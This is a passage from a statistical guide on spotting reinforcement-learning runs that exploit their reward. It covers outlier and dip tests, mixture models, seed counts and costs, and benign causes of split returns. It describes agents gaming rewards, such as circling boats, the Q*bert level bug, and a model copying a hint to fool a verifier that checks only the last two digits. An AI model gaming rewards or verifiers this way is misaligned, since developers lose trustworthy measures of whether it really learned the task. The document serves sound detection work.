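A second exploiting run is extra evidence, but it can make an outlier test less likely to detect either run, an effect statisticians call masking. With the seven boats that finished the race and only the circling boat that scored 1,215, $G$ is 2.44, above the 5 percent limit of 2.03 for a high outlier among eight values. With all three circling boats included, $G$ for the same boat falls to 1.56, below the limit of 2.18 for ten values, because the other two circlers raise both the mean and the standard deviation.

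Wheatley and Sornette measured masking in samples of 30 with three outliers close together. Testing the highest value first and working inwards detected the outliers in only 8 percent of samples, even with a statistic designed to reduce masking. A mixture model with an exponential main group and a normal outlier group detected them in 96 percent. The simulated data had that same structure, so the model would do less well on real returns. It was also poor at finding widely spread outliers. Still, when two or three high runs score nearly the same, the methods of the previous section are more suitable than a test for a single outlier.

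### Yardsticks from outside the scores

Information from outside the set of runs can show whether the highest run found an exploit when the scores alone cannot. The strongest such information is a limit on what legitimate play can earn. Suppose a boat race has 44 targets worth 25 points each, and a boat that follows the course can hit each target only once. That boat can score at most 1,100, so a run that scored 2,400 must have earned points in some other way. The analyst can conclude this without a p-value or a second run. The limit is only as reliable as the analyst's reading of the rules, so it is best to write it down before training.

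When nobody can calculate the highest possible score, earlier records are the next best comparison. The highest run's mean was eleven times the previous best on Q\*bert, which Lehman and colleagues put at around 24,000 points. The game's score counter only goes up to 99,999, which suggests that its makers never expected such scores. The middle run, at 16,673, was below the record, but it may still have found an exploit, since an exploit can add only a modest number of points.

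Beating a previous record is weaker evidence of an exploit than exceeding a calculated limit, because better training can beat a record without an exploit. Lehman and colleagues mention a lens design that performed twice as well as two families of solutions previously thought likely to be optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another project, researchers searched for ways for a six-legged robot to walk, including one in which its feet never touched the ground. They thought that was impossible, but the search found a solution in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Both results exceeded expectations, and it took inspecting the solutions to show that the first was useless and the second valid.

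Sets of runs from similar environments allow a rougher comparison. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained two evolution strategies on eight games, with three runs of each. Leaving out Pong, where scores can be negative, gives 14 sets. Excluding the set with the bug, the best run beat the second by a factor of between 1.1 and 3.5. If all the games shared one Pareto tail, those 13 factors would put its index at about 2.3. A factor of 15.8 or more would then have a probability of about 0.2 percent in any one set, or about 3 percent somewhere among the 14. The shared tail is a bold assumption, because games award points in very different ways. The comparison is a good reason to inspect the run, but it doesn't show that the run found an exploit.

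### Watching the run

A recording of a high-scoring Q\*bert game shows that the points come from a level that is already complete, which no test on the scores could reveal. In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version, said that it "certainly doesn't look right". He added that he didn't know the later version's code and doubted that the arcade game would behave the same way. Someone therefore still has to check a strange recording against the intended rules.

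The analyst should start with the highest-scoring episodes. If the bug appears in 8 of 30 games, there is a 39 percent chance that none of three randomly chosen games will show it. It is also useful to compare a high-scoring episode with a low-scoring one from the same network, because the point where they diverge often shows what triggers the extra reward.

An ASTM standard on outlying observations reserves statistical tests for cases where nobody knows a physical reason for the odd value. With training runs, the analyst can often find the reason easily by replaying a saved policy. The standard allows a laboratory to reject a value once it has found the cause, but an exploiting run should stay in the record, with a label.

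### When one run is enough

One run is enough to prove that an exploit exists and that this training method can find it, if the intended task is clearly stated and a recording or log shows where the reward came from. A developer can then repair the environment without waiting for a second case. A single score above a firm limit on legitimate play is also enough to show that something else produced it, even if the cause is still unknown.

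One high run is weak evidence of how often the exploit occurs. If one of three runs used it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the exploit rate is about 1 to 91 percent. A single high run also makes the average misleading. The mean of the three Q\*bert runs is 95,017, which is nearly six times the middle run's score and about a third of the highest. Using that mean to compare the algorithm with another would give a result that depends almost entirely on whether one run happened to find the bug.

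## How many runs each method needs

The number of runs depends on what the analyst wants to show. If a tenth of all runs exploit the reward, 29 runs will very probably include an exploiting one. At the same exploit rate, the dip test needs about 170 runs to show that the returns have two peaks, even if the returns of exploiting and non-exploiting runs are perfectly separated. These counts depend on the exploit rate $p$, which nobody knows before training, so the analyst has to plan for the lowest rate that would still matter.

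### Catching at least one exploiting run

Each run avoids the exploit with probability $1-p$, so $n$ runs all avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. To bring that below 5 percent, the analyst needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives 9 runs for an exploit rate of 30 percent, 29 for 10 percent, 59 for 5 percent and 299 for 1 percent. For a small exploit rate $p$, the number of runs is close to $3/p$.

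By the same formula, if none of $n$ runs used an exploit, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the exploit rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. The bound is 26 percent for ten runs, 9.5 percent for 30 and 3 percent for 100. If an exploit occurred in a tenth of runs and the developer's repair did nothing, ten new runs would still all be free of it 35 percent of the time.

The formula assumes that the analyst recognises every exploiting run. An analyst who watches three random games per run would notice a bug like the one in Q\*bert in only about 61 percent of the runs that exploit it. If 10 percent of runs exploit the bug, the analyst would notice it in only 6.1 percent of all runs, and would need 48 runs instead of 29. Watching more games from each run usually takes fewer resources than training 19 more runs.

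A single exploiting run adds nothing to the dip and can make a mixture component collapse, so either method needs at least two exploiting runs. For a 95 percent chance of getting at least two, the number of training runs needed rises to 14, 46, 93 and 473 for the same four rates.

### Showing two peaks with the dip test

If the two groups are tight and far apart, the dip is about $k/(2n)$, where $k$ is the number of runs in the smaller group. This averages $p/2$ regardless of the number of runs. The threshold for significance shrinks as $n$ grows, so the test needs enough runs to bring the threshold below $p/2$.

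The dip threshold is roughly a constant divided by $\sqrt n$, which is why the software described in R Documentation interpolates values of $\sqrt n\,D_n$. For planning a test at the 5 percent level, a constant of 0.52 is slightly cautious. Hennig (2009), in *Hartigan's Dip test*, looked up a dip of 0.074 for 50 observations, which corresponds to a constant of about 0.52, and found a p-value between 0.02 and 0.05. The 5 percent threshold for 50 runs is therefore below 0.074. A constant of 0.47 is too low, because it corresponds to the table's value of 0.0471 for 100 runs, and one uniform sample in ten has a larger dip than that. Maechler confirmed in *p-values for the dip test* that this value is the 90 percent point, when a reader found a misprint in the original article.

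Setting $p/2$ equal to $0.52/\sqrt n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{1.08}{p^2}$$

or about 12, 110 and 430 runs for exploit rates of 30, 10 and 5 percent. At those sizes the test succeeds only about half the time, because the number of exploiting runs varies by chance and falls below its average in about half of all sets. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the analyst needs about 23, 170 and 600 runs. Halving the exploit rate roughly quadruples the number of runs here, whereas it only doubles the number needed to see one exploit.

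The choice of dip test table has little effect on the required number of runs. Hartigan and Hartigan simulated 9,999 samples for each size, about a hundredth as many as the current table uses, and *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* notes that values in the two tables often differ in the third decimal place. A difference of 0.001 in a threshold near 0.05 changes the required number of runs by about 4 percent. Below 50 runs the square-root rule is only rough, so reading the threshold from the table is more accurate.

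Overlap between the groups matters far more. Two groups of equal size with almost no spread within each have a dip of 0.25. If the groups are normal and their means are three standard deviations apart, the dip of the whole population is only about 0.017, a third of the threshold for 100 runs. This is why Maechler's example of two such groups, with 50 values each, is usually not significant.

A test based on quantiles also needed large samples. Staudte (2014), in *Inference for Quantile Measures of Kurtosis, Peakedness and Tail-weight*, divides the range of the middle half of the values by the range of the middle quarter. The ratio is 2 for a uniform distribution and lower when the centre is sparse, as it is when the values form two separate peaks. Staudte tried the test on a U-shaped beta distribution with more than half its values within 0.1 of 0 or 1, much like success rates when most runs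 nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. The power was about 40 percent with 200 values and 80 percent with 800. The test is also unsuitable for rare exploits, because if fewer than a quarter of the runs use one and those runs all score highest, the middle half contains only ordinary runs.

### Supporting a second component

A mixture model often needs fewer runs than a test for two peaks, because it assumes that each group is normal. For example, of 23 data sets on animal ornaments that were good enough to test, Clifton and colleagues found 13 that fitted a mixture of normal distributions better than a single normal distribution, but only seven in which a test rejected a single peak.

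The number of runs follows from how fast the likelihood-ratio statistic $LR$ grows. If there really are two groups, each extra run raises it by a fixed amount $\delta$ on average. When the second component adds two parameters, as it does with a shared standard deviation, 80 percent power at the 5 percent level requires a total increase of about 9.6, so

$$n \approx \frac{9.6}{\delta}$$

$\delta$ is twice the average difference in log-density between the true mixture and the best single normal distribution. We can compute it numerically for any distance and weight. The results below are for two normal groups with equal standard deviations.

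| Distance between the means | Half the runs in the upper group | A tenth in the upper group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 490 runs | 410 runs |
| 3 standard deviations | 77 runs | 79 runs |
| 4 standard deviations | 28 runs | 31 runs |

In this range, the distance between the means affects the number of runs needed much more than the weight does. About 80 runs should therefore be enough to support the second component in the game with means of 100 and 130. A smaller group needs more runs. At three standard deviations, it takes about 125 runs if the group contains 5 percent of them and about 660 if it contains 1 percent.

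Muratov and Gnedin's star clusters provide a rough check on the calculated values. Their statistic of 27.5 for 148 clusters is 0.19 per cluster. The means are 3.4 standard deviations apart, and 0.19 lies between the calculated values for three and four standard deviations, as expected.

These figures are minimums because the 9.6 comes from a chi-squared approximation, and chance can produce larger values of $LR$ than it predicts. An analyst deciding how many runs to do should simulate returns with the expected groups, run the bootstrap test on each simulated set, and count how often it rejects a single-component model.

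The best test depends on the size of the smaller group of runs. *Power to detect normal mixtures* (Thode, 2008) compared several tests across all mixing proportions.

- When the smaller group held more than 35 percent of the values, the Engelman–Hartigan test had the most power. It finds the split into two groups that makes the values within each group most alike, and compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them.
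- Between about 15 and 35 percent, the likelihood-ratio test was best.
- Below 15 percent, the sample skewness was among the best, since a small group on one side makes the distribution lopsided.

The likelihood-ratio test is a sensible choice for an analyst who doesn't know $p$, because its power was never more than 15 percentage points below the best test's when the best test had at least 50 percent power. The skewness test is risky despite its power, because returns from a single strategy are often skewed too.

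The analyst can again use the parametric bootstrap to test whether the groups also differ in spread. According to *A likelihood ratio test of a homoscedastic normal mixture*, it seems to work well in small and medium samples.

### Estimating the exploit rate

Once someone has checked and labelled the behaviour in every run, the estimate of $p$ is the number of exploiting runs $k$ divided by the number of runs $n$. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval shows how precise this estimate is. Its lower limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more exploiting runs would have a probability of 2.5 percent, and its upper limit is the value at which $k$ or fewer would have that probability.

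| Exploiting runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 3 of 30 | 10% | 2% to 27% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5% to 18% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 8% to 12% |

We can therefore learn little about the exploit rate from the ten boats, except that it is not tiny. For zero exploits in ten runs, the upper limit of this interval is 31 percent rather than the 26 percent given earlier, because it allows a 2.5 percent rather than a 5 percent chance that the limit falls below the true rate.

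For planning, a normal approximation gives the number of runs for a margin of error $E$ on either side:

$$n \approx \frac{3.84\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

A rarer exploit calls for a smaller margin, since five percentage points either way is useless for a rate of 1 percent. A margin of half the rate takes about 36 runs at a rate of 30 percent, 140 at 10 percent, 290 at 5 percent and 1,500 at 1 percent.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which seeds the researcher drew. If the labels come from a score threshold and some exploiting runs score below it, the estimate will be too low, and adding runs won't correct it.

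### Counts for comparing two algorithms

Published advice on the number of seeds is mostly about testing whether one algorithm scores higher on average than another, not whether some runs found an exploit. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured the power of six tests for comparing algorithms on simulated and real returns. Reaching 80 percent power took more than 50 runs per algorithm when the algorithms differed by 0.5 pooled standard deviations, close to 20 when they differed by 1, and slightly more than 10 when they differed by 2.

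In one comparison using real training runs, two algorithms each trained a simulated running robot 192 times, and their mean returns differed by 0.93 standard deviations. Tests of the mean needed 10 to 15 runs per algorithm to detect this difference. With five runs each, the difference would have had to be three or four times larger.

These numbers don't apply to questions about the shape of the distribution. Averaging makes means easier to compare, because the average of many runs is close to normally distributed even if the returns have two peaks, but it also discards the shape. Suppose 70 percent of boats score about 1,000 and 30 percent score about 1,200, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. The mean is 1,060 and the overall standard deviation is 93. Even with a million runs, a test of means couldn't distinguish this algorithm from one whose returns form a single normal group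 with the same mean and standard deviation.

A comparison of means helps if the analyst already knows the loophole and can close it. Boats trained without the loophole average 1,000, which is 0.9 pooled standard deviations below the original average of 1,060. About 20 runs of each kind should be enough to detect that difference. At an exploit rate of 10 percent, the difference shrinks to 0.44 standard deviations, and the analyst needs more than 50 runs of each kind.

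Colas and colleagues also advise against the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, because it cannot show that one algorithm is better. That objection doesn't apply when comparing runs with the loophole open and closed, since any change in the distribution is of interest.

Two-peaked returns can make even simple rankings unreliable. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting in six small environments, then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing smaller samples from those runs. Each simulated paper chose the best settings and ranked the algorithms. In Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum, 47 percent of rankings were wrong with three runs, 22 percent with 30 and 1 percent with 100.

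### What researchers run, and what it costs

Researchers rarely train as many runs as any of these goals requires. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, point out that all the deep reinforcement-learning papers in Henderson and colleagues' review used five seeds or fewer. If an exploit occurs in a tenth of runs, five runs have only a 41 percent chance of including it. Researchers train so few runs mainly because each one can take so much computing. Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world agents each took five or six minutes to train on a laptop, so the 170 runs needed for the dip test would take about 16 hours. A Q\*bert run took 4,000 processor-hours, so the 29 runs needed to catch a 10 percent exploit would take 116,000. For language models trained on rewards that a program can check, such as unit tests, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*,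 describes the published frontier as a model with 32 billion parameters, dozens of graphics cards and two weeks of training. With 48 cards, that is about 16,000 card-hours per run. At an assumed price of $2 per card-hour, one run costs about $32,000, 29 runs cost about $940,000, and 170 runs cost about $5.5 million. At that scale, inspecting the behaviour in a few runs is much cheaper than training enough of them for a test on the scores.

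### Cheaper designs

Smaller models and simpler environments allow many more runs. The two-stage design in the hyperparameter benchmark suits this purpose, with a few runs at every setting and then perhaps 100 at the one setting that matters. An exploit found in a small version is a good reason to check for it in the large one.

The exploit rate may not carry over to a different model size. In the same benchmark, a DQN agent's returns on Puddle World always had two peaks, one near −600 and one near −200. Smaller training steps moved more runs into the group near −200 without changing the best performance. If one training setting can change the share of runs in each group that much, model size probably can too.

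Restarting from a shared checkpoint avoids repeating the early part of training. If the researcher trains one run to 80 percent of its length and then continues it with 29 different seeds, the total compute equals that of 6.6 full runs. The result describes only what happens after that checkpoint. If the early part of training already determines whether an agent will find the exploit, all 29 branches will behave alike and together provide little more information than one run.

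Several parent runs make the problem measurable. With $m$ branches from each parent and a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of branches that share one, a total of $N$ branches is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Ten parents with ten branches each, split at 80 percent, cost as much as 28 full runs. If $\rho$ is 0.1, they are worth 53 independent runs, but if it is 0.5, they are worth only 18, and 28 separate runs would have been better. The break-even point for this design is a correlation of about 0.29.

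Training in batches saves runs when the goal is to catch one exploit. The researcher trains ten runs, inspects them, and trains ten more only if none of them found an exploit, up to a limit of 30. If 10 percent of runs find an exploit, this method catches at least one 96 percent of the time and uses 15 runs on average. Inspecting after each batch doesn't raise the risk of a false positive, because a recording of an exploit is proof no matter how many times the researcher looked.

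Testing at the 5 percent level after each of three batches of runs can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15 percent, so each test should use a level of 1.7 percent. Inspecting runs one at a time and stopping at the first that exploits inflates the estimated rate. If the true rate is 10 percent, the estimate $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs inspected, averages 26 percent. It is better to stop at the $r$-th exploiting run, with $r$ fixed in advance at two or more, and use the estimate $(r-1)/(n-1)$, which is correct on average.

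### Runs by goal and exploit rate

The figures for the dip test assume tight groups that are far apart, and the figures for the test for a second component assume normally distributed groups three standard deviations apart. Both tests use the 5 percent significance level.

| Goal | p = 30% | p = 10% | p = 5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See at least one exploiting run (95% chance) | 9 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
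| See at least two (95% chance) | 14 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| Show two peaks with the dip test (50% chance) | 12 | 110 | 430 | 11,000 |
| Show two peaks with the dip test (80% chance) | 23 | 170 | 600 | 13,000 |
| Support a second component (80% chance) | 70 | 80 | 125 | 660 |
| Estimate p to within half its value | 36 | 140 | 290 | 1,500 |

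## Several return levels without several strategies

With enough runs, an analyst can see that returns fall into separate groups, but groups have many causes besides an exploit. Some runs may never learn the task. The scoring can also separate runs that play the same way, for example through a pass mark, a bonus or a counter that overflows. Most of these causes show up in some other measurement, which the analyst can check before concluding that any run found an exploit.

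### Runs that never learn

In Mountain Car, the car loses one point for every step it takes to reach the top of the hill. Many versions end the episode after 200 steps, so a car that never gets there scores exactly −200. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to help develop new learning algorithms, lists ten returns for one of these algorithms:

−120.6, −120.7, −124.4, −124.8, −128.8, −134.7, −141.2, −153.9, −200.0, −200.0

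Eight of the ten runs learned to climb the hill. The other two are easy to explain because they got exactly the lowest possible score. The older algorithm used for comparison scored −200 in all ten of its runs.

Failures are harder to recognise when most runs fail, because the few successes then look like exploits. The 1,000 DQN runs by Patterson and colleagues, also on Mountain Car, averaged about −425. They fell into two groups, near −450 and −250. If both groups were tight, the higher one would contain about one run in eight. A rare exploit would produce a histogram of the same shape. But a return of −250 means the car took about 250 steps to reach the top, roughly twice as many as the successful runs in the list above. An ordinary agent can beat that score, so it can be explained without an exploit.

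An analyst can compare each group with two reference scores, one from an agent that acts at random and one from a competent agent that someone has watched. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* marks the random agent's mean return on its plot of the pole-balancing runs. The lower group, near 20, did no better than the random agent. The upper group, near 250, was below 300, the benchmark's threshold for solving the task.

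A second algorithm's returns can serve as the reference for competent play. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* compares four algorithms with 100 runs each, averaging each run's return over the last quarter of training. One of them, SBEED, produced two groups of returns on Mountain Car and on Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft. Its failed runs did no better than random play. Q-learning also had two groups on Mountain Car. A third algorithm, QRC, had a single narrow group near the top in every environment. If one algorithm reaches the upper level in nearly every run, that level is probably competent play. An exploit that every run finds would produce the same pattern, so someone should still watch one of those runs.

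The most direct check is to count how often each run completes the intended task. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) describes 50 runs on a simulated genetic therapy task, whose returns formed a dense cluster of low values and a broad range of higher ones. In 16 of the runs, the completion rate at the end of training was at most 15 percent. The low-scoring policies rarely completed the required sequence of gene modifications, and the higher-scoring ones completed it more often. An exploit would instead raise the return without raising the completion rate.

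This check works best when it doesn't use the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) rewards an agent for making equations simpler, but counts an equation as solved only if the unknown stands alone and substituting the answer makes both sides equal. When training was scaled up tenfold, each run either learned the task or got stuck in a poor policy. An agent that earned reward by simplifying equations without solving them would fail the substitution check, so it could not be among the runs that learned the task.

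A low score doesn't prove that a run learned nothing. Some low-scoring agents plainly failed, like those Patterson and colleagues saw fly away in Lunar Lander or stay in a corner in every episode of a game with a cliff. But *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes an agent that scored poorly in Bank Heist because it had found a loop. Bonuses in that game reappear whenever the player changes level, and the agent collected the same one over and over until time ran out. The loop was much like that of the circling boats, but it scored less than playing the game properly.

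### One skill learned or not learned

Runs can also differ in a single skill while doing equally well at everything else. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this with far more seeds than most researchers can run. They trained language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or digit). They measured test accuracy rather than returns, but the same question about groups of seeds arises.

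In the first experiments, small networks were trained to add or count, with 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on examples up to length 35 and tested on length 40. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. None of the smallest models succeeded. A successful group appeared abruptly once the network had three layers or was wide enough for two attention heads (components that determine which earlier tokens the network draws on). The share of successful runs then grew gradually as the models got larger.

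Changes in the share of runs that succeed can make averages misleading. On the counting task, mean accuracy fell over part of the range as the networks got wider because fewer runs succeeded, even though the mean among successful runs kept rising. An analyst who compares returns across model sizes should therefore report the number of successful and unsuccessful runs as well as the average score of each group.

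The second set of experiments started from Qwen2.5, an existing family of language models. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole network further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The smaller model has half a billion parameters, and its results depended on the share of exam questions in the mixture:

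| Exam questions in the training data | Accuracy of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, one at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, which is where the upper group begins. Models in that group did nothing improper. They consistently gave valid multiple-choice answers, which models in the lower group failed to do, and some had also recovered part of their earlier knowledge. An analyst can find this out by recording the share of answers in a valid format, then computing accuracy among only those answers. The same check suits coding tasks, where a run may score zero because the grader cannot parse its output.

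The groups are unlikely to be due to chance. For the 10 percent mixture, the dip test on a continuous measure of error, instead of accuracy, rejected a single peak with p < 0.001. But the models' general training loss had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so the split appeared only on the specific skill. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format in every run at 10 percent, and its runs split into groups at lower percentages, though that last result comes from only 20 seeds per mixture.

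In the third set of experiments, the groups did correspond to different strategies. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. Both rules score nearly perfectly on sentences like those in training. On new sentences where the rules disagree, the correct rule scores 100 percent and the other scores 0. With six-layer networks and mostly helpful training data, most of the 80 runs scored 100 percent and some scored 0. The first two steps of the argument hold here, but the third fails because the upper group learned the rule the researchers wanted, and only the lower group might have taken a shortcut.

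Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such splits inside the networks. They examined ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a set of language models with saved checkpoints. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten seeds did at each of the two largest sizes. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then jumped. At the jump, several attention heads switched from attending to all earlier tokens about equally to attending to the relevant ones.

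To test whether this switch caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it. That alone recovered most of the improvement. So the successful runs do work differently inside, but they don't exploit anything. Evidence from inside a network can confirm that two groups of runs differ, but the analyst has to know what the mechanism does before calling it an exploit.

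### Pass marks that create gaps

A pass mark can split runs whose underlying skill has only one peak. Suppose boats score one point for every race they finish within 60 seconds, and the return is the share of races that earn the point. Across runs, the average finishing time is normally distributed with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation $\sigma_b$. Within a run, single races vary around that run's average $m$ with a standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The run's return is then

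$$r = \Phi\!\left(\frac{60-m}{\sigma_w}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma_b = 1$ second and $\sigma_w = 0.1$ seconds, about 87 percent of runs earn the point either in fewer than 5 percent of races or in more than 95 percent. The returns pile up near 0 and 1, although the finishing times have a single peak at 60.

The returns have two peaks if the standard deviation between runs is larger than the standard deviation between a single run's races, and one peak if it is smaller. If the two are equal, every return between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Policies whose races vary very little are therefore the most likely to produce false groups.

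Plotting the continuous quantity behind the pass mark, here the finishing time, can show whether the pass mark created the gap between returns. If the finishing times form one group around 60 seconds, it did. A boat that circled for points instead of finishing the race would have no finishing time.

A similar problem affects tests that require a whole answer to be correct. If a model gets each digit right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, it gets all 40 digits right in 67 percent of cases. With 95 percent per digit, that drops to 13 percent, and with 90 percent to 1.5 percent. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated their addition analysis with a continuous error score:

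$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ \max_i\, L_i(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test sums and $L_i(x)$ is the loss on the $i$-th token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The formula takes the highest token loss in each answer and averages it over all answers. If the probability of a correct digit falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the model may switch to a wrong digit, making the whole answer wrong, but the loss rises only from 0.67 to 0.71.

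The two groups remained under this measure, most clearly at the sizes where accuracy had split most. On the counting task, the failing runs formed a wide bump instead of a sharp peak. The groups in this study therefore reflect real differences between models, but that result doesn't carry over to other data.

Pass-or-fail scoring can also hide groups. Nearly all the Qwen models whose training data was 5 percent exam questions had accuracies close to zero, but their continuous losses fell into separate clusters, so they were failing to different degrees.

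The mix of test items can also create false groups. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a repair to a model that clicks on screens took hold about 80 percent of the time in some runs and about 9 percent in others. The mix of screens was not the cause, because success still ranged from 0 to 94 percent on the 16 screens that called for the same kind of click. The paper describes a dip test on ten seeds as rejecting a single peak, but the p-value was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the statistical support for two groups is weaker than the paper suggests.

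### Counters that overflow

In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter goes back to zero at one million points, and the emulator reports this as a reward of −1,000,000. Toromanoff and colleagues saw their agent's scores rise to a million and then jump between zero and a million. The agent was playing almost perfectly and passing a million points many times before it died. They found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender.

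Averaging over many episodes can make this fault produce two distinct groups, with the stronger runs in the lower one. Suppose the strongest runs pass a million several times per game, so that the counter is equally likely to end anywhere between zero and a million. Averaged over 100 games, their recorded returns will lie near 500,000, with a standard error of about 29,000. Weaker runs that always die at 900,000 never trigger the overflow, so their full scores are recorded. An analyst might then suspect the weaker runs of an exploit because they form the upper group.

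This error appears in the log as a single huge negative reward. Toromanoff and colleagues found no genuine reward below −1,000 in any of the 61 games they tested, so they recommend tracking rewards below that level and ignoring them. Leaving out the false penalty restores the true score, but an analyst who saved only the total for each episode cannot make this correction.

Other quirks of the emulator produce unusually low scores. Breakout doesn't start until the player presses a particular button, and an agent can go a long time without pressing it. BattleZone sometimes freezes, and then even 20 hours of random actions neither earn a reward nor end the episode. Recording the longest stretch without reward identifies both cases. Toromanoff and colleagues end an episode after five minutes without a reward.

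### Bonuses, ceilings and time limits

Many games give a large bonus for completing a level, so a small difference in skill can produce a large difference in return. Suppose the boats race on a series of courses and earn 300 extra points for each one they finish. Runs that usually finish one, two or three courses will form groups at least 300 points apart, even if all the boats steer the same way. Toromanoff and colleagues describe a real agent that stayed on the first level of Kangaroo, where it learned to collect easy rewards and never tried to reach the second.

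To check for this, the analyst records the number of game levels completed and subtracts the bonuses from each return. If the remaining points form one group per level, with more points for more levels, ordinary progress explains the gaps. With the Q\*bert bug, by contrast, the score rises while the level stays the same.

Runs that reach an environment's maximum score form a tight group at the top. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reports that its method reached the highest possible score in the game Private Eye in four of five runs. In *RLDISCOVER*, two of three runs on the pole-balancing task reached that environment's limit of 500. A tie at a documented maximum needs no special explanation, but it doesn't rule out an exploit.

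Time limits have a similar effect. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. If some runs learn to survive until the limit and others don't, the survivors will form a tight group far above the rest. The analyst can see this from episode lengths, but the circling boats also last until time runs out, so the analyst should also compare points per minute and find out what earns the points.

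In Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues' agents averaged 1.73 million points under the standard limit of 400,000 frames. Without the limit, one agent often passed 40 million points in 12.5 million frames, or about 58 hours of play. Its score was over 20 times higher because it played longer, even though the scoring rate fell from about 4.3 points per frame to about 3.2.

A wrongly recorded time limit can make a score look impossible. Toromanoff and colleagues consider a published score of 2,311,815 on Atlantis almost certainly wrong because an agent could hardly earn that much in 30 minutes. The analyst should confirm that every run had the same time limit in evaluation before treating a score above a calculated maximum as proof of an exploit.

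### Runs stopped before or after the same jump

If every run eventually makes the same jump in learning, but at a different time, stopping them all at the same step creates two groups, those that have jumped and those that haven't. Suppose the jump comes after 100,000 training steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000. If training ends at 80,000 steps, about 16 percent of runs will have jumped. At 100,000 steps the share is half, and at 140,000 it is 98 percent. The stopping point changes the sizes of the groups but not their score levels.

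Patterson and colleagues advise checking whether the learning curve is still rising or has levelled off. That works for gradual progress, such as Ecoffet and colleagues' runs on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where one version of their method was still improving when training ended. It can fail for sudden jumps. In the Pythia models, the probability of the right answer stayed low until shortly before the jump, so a learning curve for that skill would have looked as if it had already levelled off.

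A better check is to train all the runs for longer, including the upper group so that the comparison stays fair. If the low runs move up one by one, the groups were stages of the same process. This doesn't rule out an exploit in the upper group, because runs can also discover an exploit at different times, as in the coding experiments by Deng and colleagues. To tell whether the agent learned the task or found an exploit, the analyst can score the checkpoints saved just before and after the jump on a measure of the intended task that training did not reward, such as hidden tests. That score rises with the return if the agent learned the task, but stays flat or falls if it found an exploit.

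## One return level hiding several strategies

Returns that form a single group don't show that all the runs earn their reward in the same way, or that none of them uses an exploit. Tests for a second peak only compare the runs with each other, so they can detect an exploit only if some runs use it, others don't, and the two kinds of run earn clearly different returns. Even then, if one kind is rare, its returns may form only a shoulder on the main peak.

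### Every run uses the exploit

If all ten boats had circled the lagoon, the exploit rate would be 100 percent and their returns would form a single peak near 1,200.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) produced this outcome with a small language model in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic verifier determines which responses earn a reward. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table in the prompt, and write out the resulting 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and at least one mistake before them, so a model that copied the hint earned the reward with a wrong answer.

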